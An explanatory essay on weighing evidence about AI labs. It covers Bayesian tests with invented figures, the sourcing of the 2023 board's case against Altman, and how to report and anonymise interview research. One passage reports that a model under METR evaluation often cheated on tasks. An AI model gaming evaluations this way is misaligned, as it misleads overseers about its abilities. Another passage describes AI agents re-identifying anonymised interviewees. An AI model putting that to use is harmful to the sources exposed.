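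A **smoking-gun test** checks for evidence that would exist only if a claim were true. If a lab says it completed a full review before a release, such evidence could be an email that a reviewer sent the day before the release, describing a flaw that only the full review could have exposed. Finding the email would nearly prove the claim, but failing to find it would barely weaken the claim, because most completed reviews would leave no such email.

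Evidence that meets neither standard is a **straw in the wind**, and evidence that meets both is **doubly decisive**. The table gives invented probabilities for each kind of evidence and shows how much it would change the belief of someone who started out 50% confident in the claim.

| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
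|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | An executive says the lab completed the review | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Hoop | A dated entry in the review software | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | The reviewer's email about the flaw | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Doubly decisive | A reliable log showing that the release stayed locked until the reviewers signed | 98% | 1% | 99% | 2% |

In the first row, an executive's assurance hardly changes the belief, but a failure to give one cuts it to 20%, because on these figures an executive who could truthfully say yes nearly always would. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask for the assurance even when they expect to get it and it would tell them little. The drop would be much smaller if the company's lawyers had told executives not to discuss any release.

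### A worked example

The percentages in the table come from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 are 75%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The figures below are again invented. The claim is still that the lab completed its review before release, and the outsider starts at even odds.

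1. An executive says that the lab completed the review. The probability of this is 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.80 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.19. The odds rise to 1.19 to 1, or 54%.
2. The outsider asks for the record, and the company fails to produce it. The probability of this is 0.30 if the claim is true, since companies have other reasons to refuse, and 0.95 if it is false. The ratio is 0.32, and the odds fall to 0.375 to 1, or 27%.
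3. Three insiders deny that the review took place. Each denial is three times likelier if the claim is false, so each has a ratio of one third. If the insiders are independent, the outsider multiplies by one third three times and reaches about 1%. If all three are repeating one person, the outsider multiplies only once and reaches 11%.

Often the outsider doesn't know whether the insiders are independent. Even a 50% chance that they share a source weakens their evidence almost as much as knowing that they do. Suppose an independent insider would deny the review with probability 0.6 if the claim is false and 0.2 if it is true. Three independent denials are 27 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. With a 50% chance that all three depend on one person, they are only about four times as likely, which leaves the outsider with a 9% probability that the claim is true. The drop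 is so large because three matching denials are more likely when the insiders share a source, so seeing them is also evidence of a shared source.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | After the executive and the record request | With three independent denials | With one denial repeated three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 1% | 11% |
| The outsider starts out 90% confident in the claim | 77% | 11% | 53% |
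| The executive would rarely say this if it were false (0.20) | 60% | 5% | 33% |
| The company refuses nearly all such requests (0.90 if the claim is true) | 53% | 4% | 27% |
| Each denial is only 1.5 times likelier if the claim is false | 27% | 10% | 20% |
| The company produces a genuine record (0.70 if true, 0.05 if false) | 94% | 38% | 85% |

The record makes the largest difference to how likely the claim is to be true. If the company produces the record, the claim is still quite likely even after three people have repeated one insider's denial. If three people independently deny the claim, the outsider should wonder whether the record shows a review that staff began but didn't finish.

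Starting beliefs matter most when the evidence is thin. After one insider denies that the review happened, someone who began at even odds puts the chance that it did at 11%, while someone who trusted the company puts it at 53%, and neither has made a mistake. After three independent denials, their estimates fall to 1% and 11%, so both think the review probably didn't happen.

The executive's statement is useful only if making a false one would be risky. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk could have that effect, as could testimony under oath. An outsider with a week to spare would do better to trace the three denials to their origin than to seek assurance from another executive.

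The calculation also assumes that the executive's statement and the missing record are independent evidence. If the same lawyer wrote the statement and refused the request, both may reflect a single legal strategy, and multiplying the two ratios would count that strategy twice. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, so an outsider should try a range for each. If the conclusion changes from "probably" to "probably not" within those ranges, it isn't ready to publish.

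### When silence is informative

In the example, the company's failure to produce the record weakened the claim more than one insider's denial did. The reasoning behind such inferences goes back to two 1981 papers, in which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a buyer should suspect a seller who keeps quiet.

Suppose ten labs have done safety reviews that deserve scores from 1 to 10, one lab at each score. Every lab can prove its score without spending anything, and none can fake one. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each lab has the average score of 5.5, so the labs with 6 or more gain by publishing. Outsiders then know that the silent labs score between 1 and 5 and assume an average of 3, so the labs with 4 and 5 gain by publishing too. The lab with 3 then publishes for the same reason, followed by the lab with 2. Outsiders can then infer that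 the one lab still silent has a score of 1.

The argument holds only if publishing does not harm the lab. Suppose that publishing hurts a lab as much as losing two points would, perhaps because competitors learn something from the details. The process then stops early, and every lab from 1 to 5 stays silent. A silent lab could be the worst of the ten or close to average.

Outsiders also have to know that the lab has something to publish. Suppose half the labs, regardless of quality, kept no usable record of their reviews, and nobody can tell which half. A lab with a provable score of 4 or less can then stay silent and pass for a lab without records, and outsiders who reason correctly will rate a silent lab at about 4.6. Poor record-keeping therefore protects bad labs as well as careless ones, which is one reason to require labs by law to keep records, even if the records stay confidential.

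A refusal to release records is also weaker evidence of a problem when the lab is secretive in general. A lab that never releases its committee's minutes will withhold favorable ones as well as damaging ones, so its refusal is almost no evidence of what they contain.

An outsider can learn more from a lab's silence by asking for information the lab could reveal with little harm. A lab may have good reasons to withhold the minutes of a review, but fewer reasons to withhold its date and the job title of whoever approved it. Asking about several releases at once also helps. If the lab gives dates for four of them and won't discuss the fifth, a general policy of secrecy can't explain the difference. If the records are confidential, the outsider can suggest that an assessor who already works with the lab inspect them and confirm only whether they exist.

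In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people weren't sceptical enough about information that others had chosen to withhold. An AI lab with bad results may therefore gain by withholding them.

In November 2023, many people made the opposite mistake about OpenAI's directors, understandably assuming that they would have published strong evidence if they had it. On legal advice, the directors announced only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them. Reid Hoffman, an investor in the company, later recalled looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and finding nothing.

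The directors had Sutskever's 52-page memo but had good reasons not to publish it. Publishing it would have exposed the executives who supplied the material, and Sutskever had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. So the directors' silence was only a weak sign that they lacked evidence. It was better evidence that they had no single shocking fact, because they could have told the public such a fact in a sentence. Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

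### Which accusations go back to Murati

Altman's firing is a good case for these methods because several of the people behind it have since testified about what they knew and how they knew it. Some of the accusations came from the directors' own dealings with him. Others came from executives, and most of those accusations originated with Murati.

| Accusation against Altman | Who knew at first hand | Does it go back to Murati? |
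|---|---|---|
| He told the directors that a safety panel had approved GPT-4 features when it had not | The directors who heard him, and the panel | No |
| He launched ChatGPT without telling them | The directors | No |
| He did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | The directors, with the fund's legal papers as a check | Apparently not |
| He misled a director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed | That director and McCauley | No |
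| He said that the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review | Murati, with Kwon's message as a check | Yes |
| He set executives against each other | Murati for several examples, Sutskever for at least one | Mostly |
| Y Combinator had pushed him out for similar behaviour | People at Y Combinator | Yes, and she had heard it from someone else |

The ChatGPT accusation is particularly well supported. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported that Toner told an interviewer the directors had learned about the product on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, noted that she repeated this under oath two years later. Zilis, who was also a director at the time, gave a similar account, so the claim doesn't rest on Toner alone. Toner added that she wasn't surprised, because she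 was used to the board not being well informed.

The Startup Fund accusation is easier to check because ownership leaves legal records. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund, and he said he didn't benefit from it. He could have owned it without benefiting from it. The fund's papers could show who owned it and who was entitled to its profits, but not what he had told the directors.

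*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports the accusation about McCauley. McCauley would know whether she had wanted Toner to leave, but only the other director heard what Altman said about it. An outsider would need that director's account, ideally from a message written that day, to rule out a misunderstanding.

The directors' case is more than the complaints of a single executive, but Sutskever's memo does not independently confirm what Murati said, because it largely repeats her.

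### What Sutskever knew first-hand

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is unusually helpful here because OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo and asked Sutskever how he knew what it said. He testified that "most or all" of the screenshots had come from Murati, including all of those in the section on GPT-4 Turbo. He had not spoken to Kwon about that episode and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

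The passage about Y Combinator was even further from its source. Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, had spoken to Murati, who then told Sutskever, and Sutskever didn't check with Lightcap. A claim about why Brockman had left an earlier employer also came from Murati, and Sutskever didn't ask Brockman about it. He said that checking hadn't occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

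Sutskever had direct knowledge of at least one episode. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, then a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. This is better evidence than a screenshot from someone else, but it doesn't show what Altman intended. He might have lied to one of them, changed his mind between conversations, or been trying to please both. Pachocki's recollections and any messages he wrote at the time would help.

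The memo did suggest that the directors talk to other people, including McGrew, the vice president of research. Sutskever didn't know whether they had. He also knew of no director who had spoken to Peter Welinder, whom the memo named as a witness. When the lawyer asked whether he had been wrong to rely on secondhand knowledge, he called it "an invitation for further investigation".

A weak chain of evidence doesn't make a claim false. Several Y Combinator founders and partners, whose knowledge didn't depend on Murati, later told reporters that Altman's departure was not entirely mutual. Altman says he wasn't fired and didn't resist leaving. Paul Graham, a founder of the firm, has said publicly that its leaders wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Sutskever had poor grounds for what he wrote, but he may have been at least partly right.

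### How far to trust Murati and Sutskever

Much of the memo goes back to Murati, so her reliability matters a great deal. She wrote her September 2022 document more than a year before the firing, while she still worked for Altman, and apparently gave it to him. Someone inventing grievances would be less likely to put them in writing to the person accused. The document also shows that she didn't make up her later complaints about chaos and undermined executives for the trial. But it is still her own account, so it supports her consistency without independently confirming what she says.

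Murati's behaviour after the firing is harder to interpret. According to Field, she exchanged 78 texts with Altman over 14 hours and was the first to sign the letter threatening to leave. Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and seemed uninterested in telling staff that her own conversations had influenced the directors.

Murati's signature on the letter is only weak evidence that she never believed her accusations. She testified that the company was close to falling apart and that the directors hadn't followed a process people could trust, and a person who believed every word of the memo might have signed for those reasons. She has since said that everything she shared was accurate.

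The same applies to Sutskever's change of mind. He testified that he signed the letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, which he could have wanted whether or not Altman had lied. His financial interest makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more believable. He said at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), so he stood to lose a lot if his testimony damaged the company.

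But Sutskever was not a neutral investigator. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and waiting for a time when most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. The Star's headline, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), goes further. In his deposition, Sutskever said only that he had considered the removal for that long, and that the directors asked him for screenshots after they began talking. The difference matters because a year of collecting evidence would have given him much more opportunity to choose what supported his view. The full trial transcript should show which description is closer to what he said in court.

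The Star also reports that Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". They could have influenced each other's judgement as well as shared screenshots, so their agreement that Altman was a bad leader is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

### Whether safety was the main reason

Later accounts of the firing often give safety a central place. Fortune wrote in 2025 that it was initially attributed to concerns about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety". The directors' announcement did not mention safety. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as interim chief executive two days later, wrote that they hadn't removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He presumably learned this from the directors, so his statement is evidence of what they were saying at the time and isn't an independent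 account of their motives.

There is real evidence that safety mattered to the directors who removed Altman. Several of the examples they gave involved missing safety approvals. After GPT-4's release, Leike had emailed board members that OpenAI was putting products and revenue first, AI capabilities second and safety third. McCauley had written to her colleagues that the board should increase its scrutiny. Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) among those goals.

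But if a safety dispute was the main reason, the directors' messages from October and November 2023 should discuss a particular model, test or release that they thought Altman was handling dangerously. None of the published evidence discussed here shows them doing so. GPT-4 Turbo is the nearest candidate, but the memo used that episode as an example of lying. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Toner described a pattern of dishonesty and resistance to oversight.

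The explanation that best fits the sources is that the directors no longer trusted Altman to tell them what they needed to know. They thought he had misled them about safety, among other subjects, and concern about safety was probably why some of them cared so much about his honesty. This explanation is consistent with both OpenAI's claim that product safety wasn't the reason for the firing and the directors' claim that his conduct made their safety work impossible. But four people voted, and each may have had a different main reason.

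OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about ties between the directors and Anthropic. He testified that OpenAI and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger on the weekend after the firing, that he opposed it, and that he remembered Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. If a merger had been the motive for the firing, there should be earlier messages about it. Sutskever had heard speculation about contacts with Anthropic but nothing definite. His testimony is evidence that a merger was planned after the firing, but very little evidence that it was the motive.

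Toner may also have had a personal interest in the result. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic and thought was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed her possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Sutskever and Toner voted the same way a few weeks later, which is more telling because he was not simply protecting an ally.

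### What is established, disputed and unknown

Testimony and documents establish the basic sequence. Directors already doubted Altman's candour when Sutskever raised his own concerns with them. Sutskever prepared the memo at their request, using mostly material from Murati. On 16 November 2023, he, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. Within days, Murati and Sutskever had signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

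Altman's honesty is still in dispute. He testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest and that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Witnesses who disagreed about whether to fire him described similar behaviour, so he probably gave people misleading or conflicting accounts. It is less clear whether he did so knowingly, and that may vary between episodes.

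The fairness of the process is a separate dispute. Sutskever called it rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. Murati said it lacked transparency and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. But during the crisis, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". She may have found those reasons inadequate, or wanted reasons she could give to the staff.

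Outsiders don't yet know whether the directors would have dismissed Altman without Murati's material. Toner's testimony suggests that it mattered a lot, but people who already distrust someone may overestimate how much new evidence changed their minds. Outsiders also don't know how much of the memo the directors checked before they voted. D'Angelo, the only one of the four who kept his seat, should be able to answer both questions. Sutskever thought D'Angelo was probably the director who had asked him for the memo.

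## Reporting the findings so that others can judge them

Readers can tell how much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati only because his deposition became public. Most people who talk about a frontier lab never testify, so readers depend on the author to explain how each source knew something and what the author couldn't find out. They need to know at least:

- whom the author approached, how the author found them, and how many refused or never replied
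- what access terms the company set, and whether it could change or block the text
- what the author saw directly, and what other people described
- which claims the company disputes, and on what grounds

### What published interview studies leave out

Even articles in academic journals often omit this information. For *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, Tuncel searched 14,750 articles published in 13 leading political science journals from 2000 to 2023 and found 145 based on elite interviews. Tuncel read each of the 145 in full, along with any online appendix, and recorded what the author had disclosed.

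| What the author left out | Share of the 145 articles |
|---|---|
| The number of interviews | 26% |
| How the author recruited interviewees | 71% |
| A list of interviewees, even by role | 82% |
| Why the author named people or kept them anonymous | 88% |
| The questions | 90% |

Confidentiality could explain why authors left out interviewees' names, but rarely why they left out the number of interviews. Among the articles that gave this number, it ranged from two to 513, so readers of the other articles can't guess how much evidence there was.

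About 30% of the articles had an appendix on the interviews. Authors who supplied an online appendix were significantly more likely to list their interviewees, describe how they obtained consent, explain their decisions about anonymity and report an ethics review. This association doesn't establish Tuncel's conclusion that appendices improve reporting, because careful researchers may be more likely both to write an appendix and to disclose these details. Appendices and ethics reporting also became more common in recent years, perhaps because journals began asking for them.

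The study excluded books and didn't cover journalism, where most investigations of AI labs appear. It also measured disclosure, not quality. An author can document every interview fully and still have talked to the wrong people, and Tuncel notes that transparent research isn't necessarily good research.

### A sample interview appendix

*How to Report Interview Data* (Pekkanen and Bleich, 2013) proposes a standard "interview methods appendix". In it, researchers explain how they drew up their list of people to interview and report who agreed, who refused and who didn't answer. Survey researchers already report response rates, because people who refuse may differ from people who agree. The appendix also covers how the researchers found people outside the original list, the format and length of the interviews, and how they recorded them.

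Here is an invented example, for a study of six release decisions at three labs.

| Group | Approached | Interviewed | Refused | No reply | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and directors | 18 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 28% |
| Safety committee members | 15 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 27% |
| Staff who ran the tests | 36 | 9 | 8 | 19 | 25% |
| Former employees | 30 | 18 | 5 | 7 | 60% |
| Outside testers | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
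| Total | 111 | 42 | 32 | 37 | 38% |

Reporting only the total would mislead readers, because only 26% of the people still at the labs gave interviews, compared with 60% of former employees. If 15 of the 18 former employees, three of the six outside testers and six of the 18 people still at the labs called the tests rushed, the author could truthfully write that most interviewees thought so, although only a third of those still at the labs did.

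The rest of the appendix could fit on a page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding people | 74 names from papers, system cards and court records, and 37 from interviewees |
| Access terms | Labs A and B arranged interviews with executives and could comment on accuracy. Lab C declined to take part |
| Format | Interviews of 25 to 90 minutes, mostly by video, with the main questions attached |
| Record | Recordings of 24 interviews and notes on the other 18 |
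| Seen directly | Committee minutes for two of the six decisions |
| Known only from interviews | The committees' discussions of the other four |
| Saturation | Reached on the order of events at labs A and B, but not on executives' reasons or on anything at lab C |
| Disputed | Lab A disputes the date of one meeting. Lab C disputes that its testers lacked time |
| Withheld | Names, departure dates, and the number of interviewees from each group at each lab |

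Pekkanen and Bleich want authors to report whether they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews reveal nothing new. This is useful, but an author can also reach saturation because everyone at a lab has heard the same story from the same person. For each main finding, the author should therefore also state how many interviewees knew it firsthand.

### Disclosing the terms

METR's reports contain some unusually frank descriptions of access terms. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided and disclosed that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions after their review. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public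 information, so readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

The terms were better for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), because the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR still disclosed several weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it thought was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but not whether another company joined and then withdrew. An author can avoid this problem by publishing the list of invited companies before showing any of them a result.

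Readers can also learn from a short label whether a developer was involved in an evaluation. On its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR marks each of its 15 model evaluation reports as "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Only three are marked "No company involvement", all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Protecting sources in a small workforce

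Details that help readers judge a source can also help an employer identify that source. In *Evidence from Researcher Interactions with Human Participants*, Shesterinina, Pollack and Arriola (2018) summarised a consultation among political scientists. Perhaps the most frequent concern was that someone could identify a speaker from an anonymised transcript. Even a description of how the researcher recruited people can provide clues.

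AI has made it much easier to re-identify people in anonymized interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people used AI at work, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and used an AI model with web search to link six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents.

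Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, then tested a larger set of artificial interviews based on 822 real people. The best models identified 47% to 48% of them. When the researchers masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had identified, at least one model still identified the right person in 85% of the sample. These people had all described themselves publicly online, so the rates would probably be lower for most employees. But many lab researchers also have public profiles, and their employers have private records that can't be found by searching the web.

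A broad description, such as "a person who saw the test results", reveals less about the source's identity and still shows that the source had direct knowledge. The description must also be true, and the author should never describe one person in two ways that make them look like two sources.

Tables can also reveal who talked, so the sample appendix gives response rates by group but not by lab, because each lab's committee has only a few members. Naming the people who refused could be even worse. If an article named four of a committee's five members as having refused, the company would know that the fifth had talked.

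Academic authors often give each interviewee a code, such as "Interviewee 7", so that readers can see when several quotations come from one person. The codes also let the company combine everything Interviewee 7 said, which could reveal who that person is. If the company has few employees, it is safer to leave out the codes and state how many interviewees support each finding.

An author can also deposit the transcripts in an archive that keeps them closed for a fixed period. This preserves the evidence for later researchers, but a court can order the archive to release it, so an author shouldn't promise more secrecy than the law allows. Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that their interviews would stay secret until they died, and American courts later ordered the college to hand over some of the interviews for a police investigation.

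A trusted second reader can check quotations against the notes, learn who the sources are, and publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the findings. The reader should be independent of the author and the company. METR plays a similar role when it reads the private version of a Risk Report. For its November review of Anthropic's section on automated research, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

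But a second reader's approval is still a judgement that others can't examine. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is so immature that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. This is a good reason to publish test results and methods, but a much weaker reason to name an employee who described a meeting. The American Political Science Association's 2012 ethics guide, which Shesterinina and colleagues discuss, lets researchers withhold data over well-founded confidentiality concerns, but tells them to resolve reasonable doubts in favour of disclosure. When a source could lose their job, the author should instead resolve doubts about identifying details in favour of withholding them.

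### The company's right of reply

Before publication, the author should send the company each specific claim about it and give its staff enough time to look up the records. METR sent the companies in its Frontier Risk Report a draft one week before publication, to notify them rather than to seek approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. Anyone the author criticises by name should get a separate chance to reply, because the company's lawyers may protect the company at that person's expense.

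To protect sources, the request should describe the event and its date without quoting leaked documents.

Suppose the author asks whether a lab released a model before it had finished the hacking tests. The lab's answer determines what the author should do next:

| The lab's answer | What it disputes | What the author should do |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety extremely seriously." | Nothing | Write that the lab did not address the claim |
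| "This account is inaccurate." | Something, but it isn't clear what | Ask which part is wrong, then print the denial and any refusal to elaborate |
| "The tests ended on 8 May, and here is the log." | The claim itself | Check the log, and drop or change the claim if the log supports the lab |

A company's bare denial is weak evidence, because many companies would deny a damaging claim whether or not it was true. The author should still print the denial beside the claim, in the company's own words. If the other evidence is strong, the author can then explain why it outweighs the denial, since printing only the two opposing statements would make the evidence look more evenly balanced than it is.

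Li printed a reply of this kind from Anthropic, which said that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts and that the redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic didn't deny that someone could identify the participants, only that it had undertaken to prevent this. Li also pointed out that the script for interviews with the general workforce included an assurance that people's answers wouldn't be "personally attributed" to them. Readers can therefore accept Li's finding and still disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise.

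### Wording that matches the evidence

The verb and the description of the source should show how strong the evidence is.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The lab released the model before finishing the tests." | A reliable record, with no credible evidence against it |
| "The lab probably released the model before finishing the tests." | Several independent first-hand accounts, but no record |
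| "Two people who worked on the tests said they had not finished." | First-hand accounts that the author couldn't confirm |
| "Two people said they had heard that the tests were unfinished." | Second-hand accounts, which are often better left out |
| "It is unclear whether the lab had finished the tests." | Evidence that conflicts or is too thin |

Readers interpret words like "probably" very differently, so it helps to define them. American intelligence agencies, for example, use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%. An author who borrows this scale should give the numbers the first time each term appears.

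An exact figure can also suggest too much confidence. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the length of software task, measured by how long it would take a human, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and wrote that none was a robust measurement. If it had published only the first, readers could not have seen how much the estimate depended on scoring.

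People who repeat a result can drop its careful wording, as news summaries of METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress did. By contrast, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) gave a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, mentioned the wide uncertainty, and specified that the comparison was with March 2024 to October 2025. Authors can't control how others summarize their results, but they can put the range in the same sentence as the estimate and write the headline and summary themselves.

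### Correcting mistakes

A correction should give the date, the original statement, the new one, and whether any conclusion changes. METR did much of this in May 2026 when it reported that one of the five survey respondents it had described in March had never changed their answer. If METR had edited the text without a notice, readers would have had two versions and no explanation, as happened with Y Combinator's post about Altman.

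Some corrections affect more than one sentence. If an author learns that two of three supposedly independent witnesses had repeated the third's account, the author should recount the article's first-hand sources and reassess every "probably" that depended on them. The author should also check whether the correction reveals anything about the witnesses, then send it to the company, the second reader and any publication that repeated the original claim.
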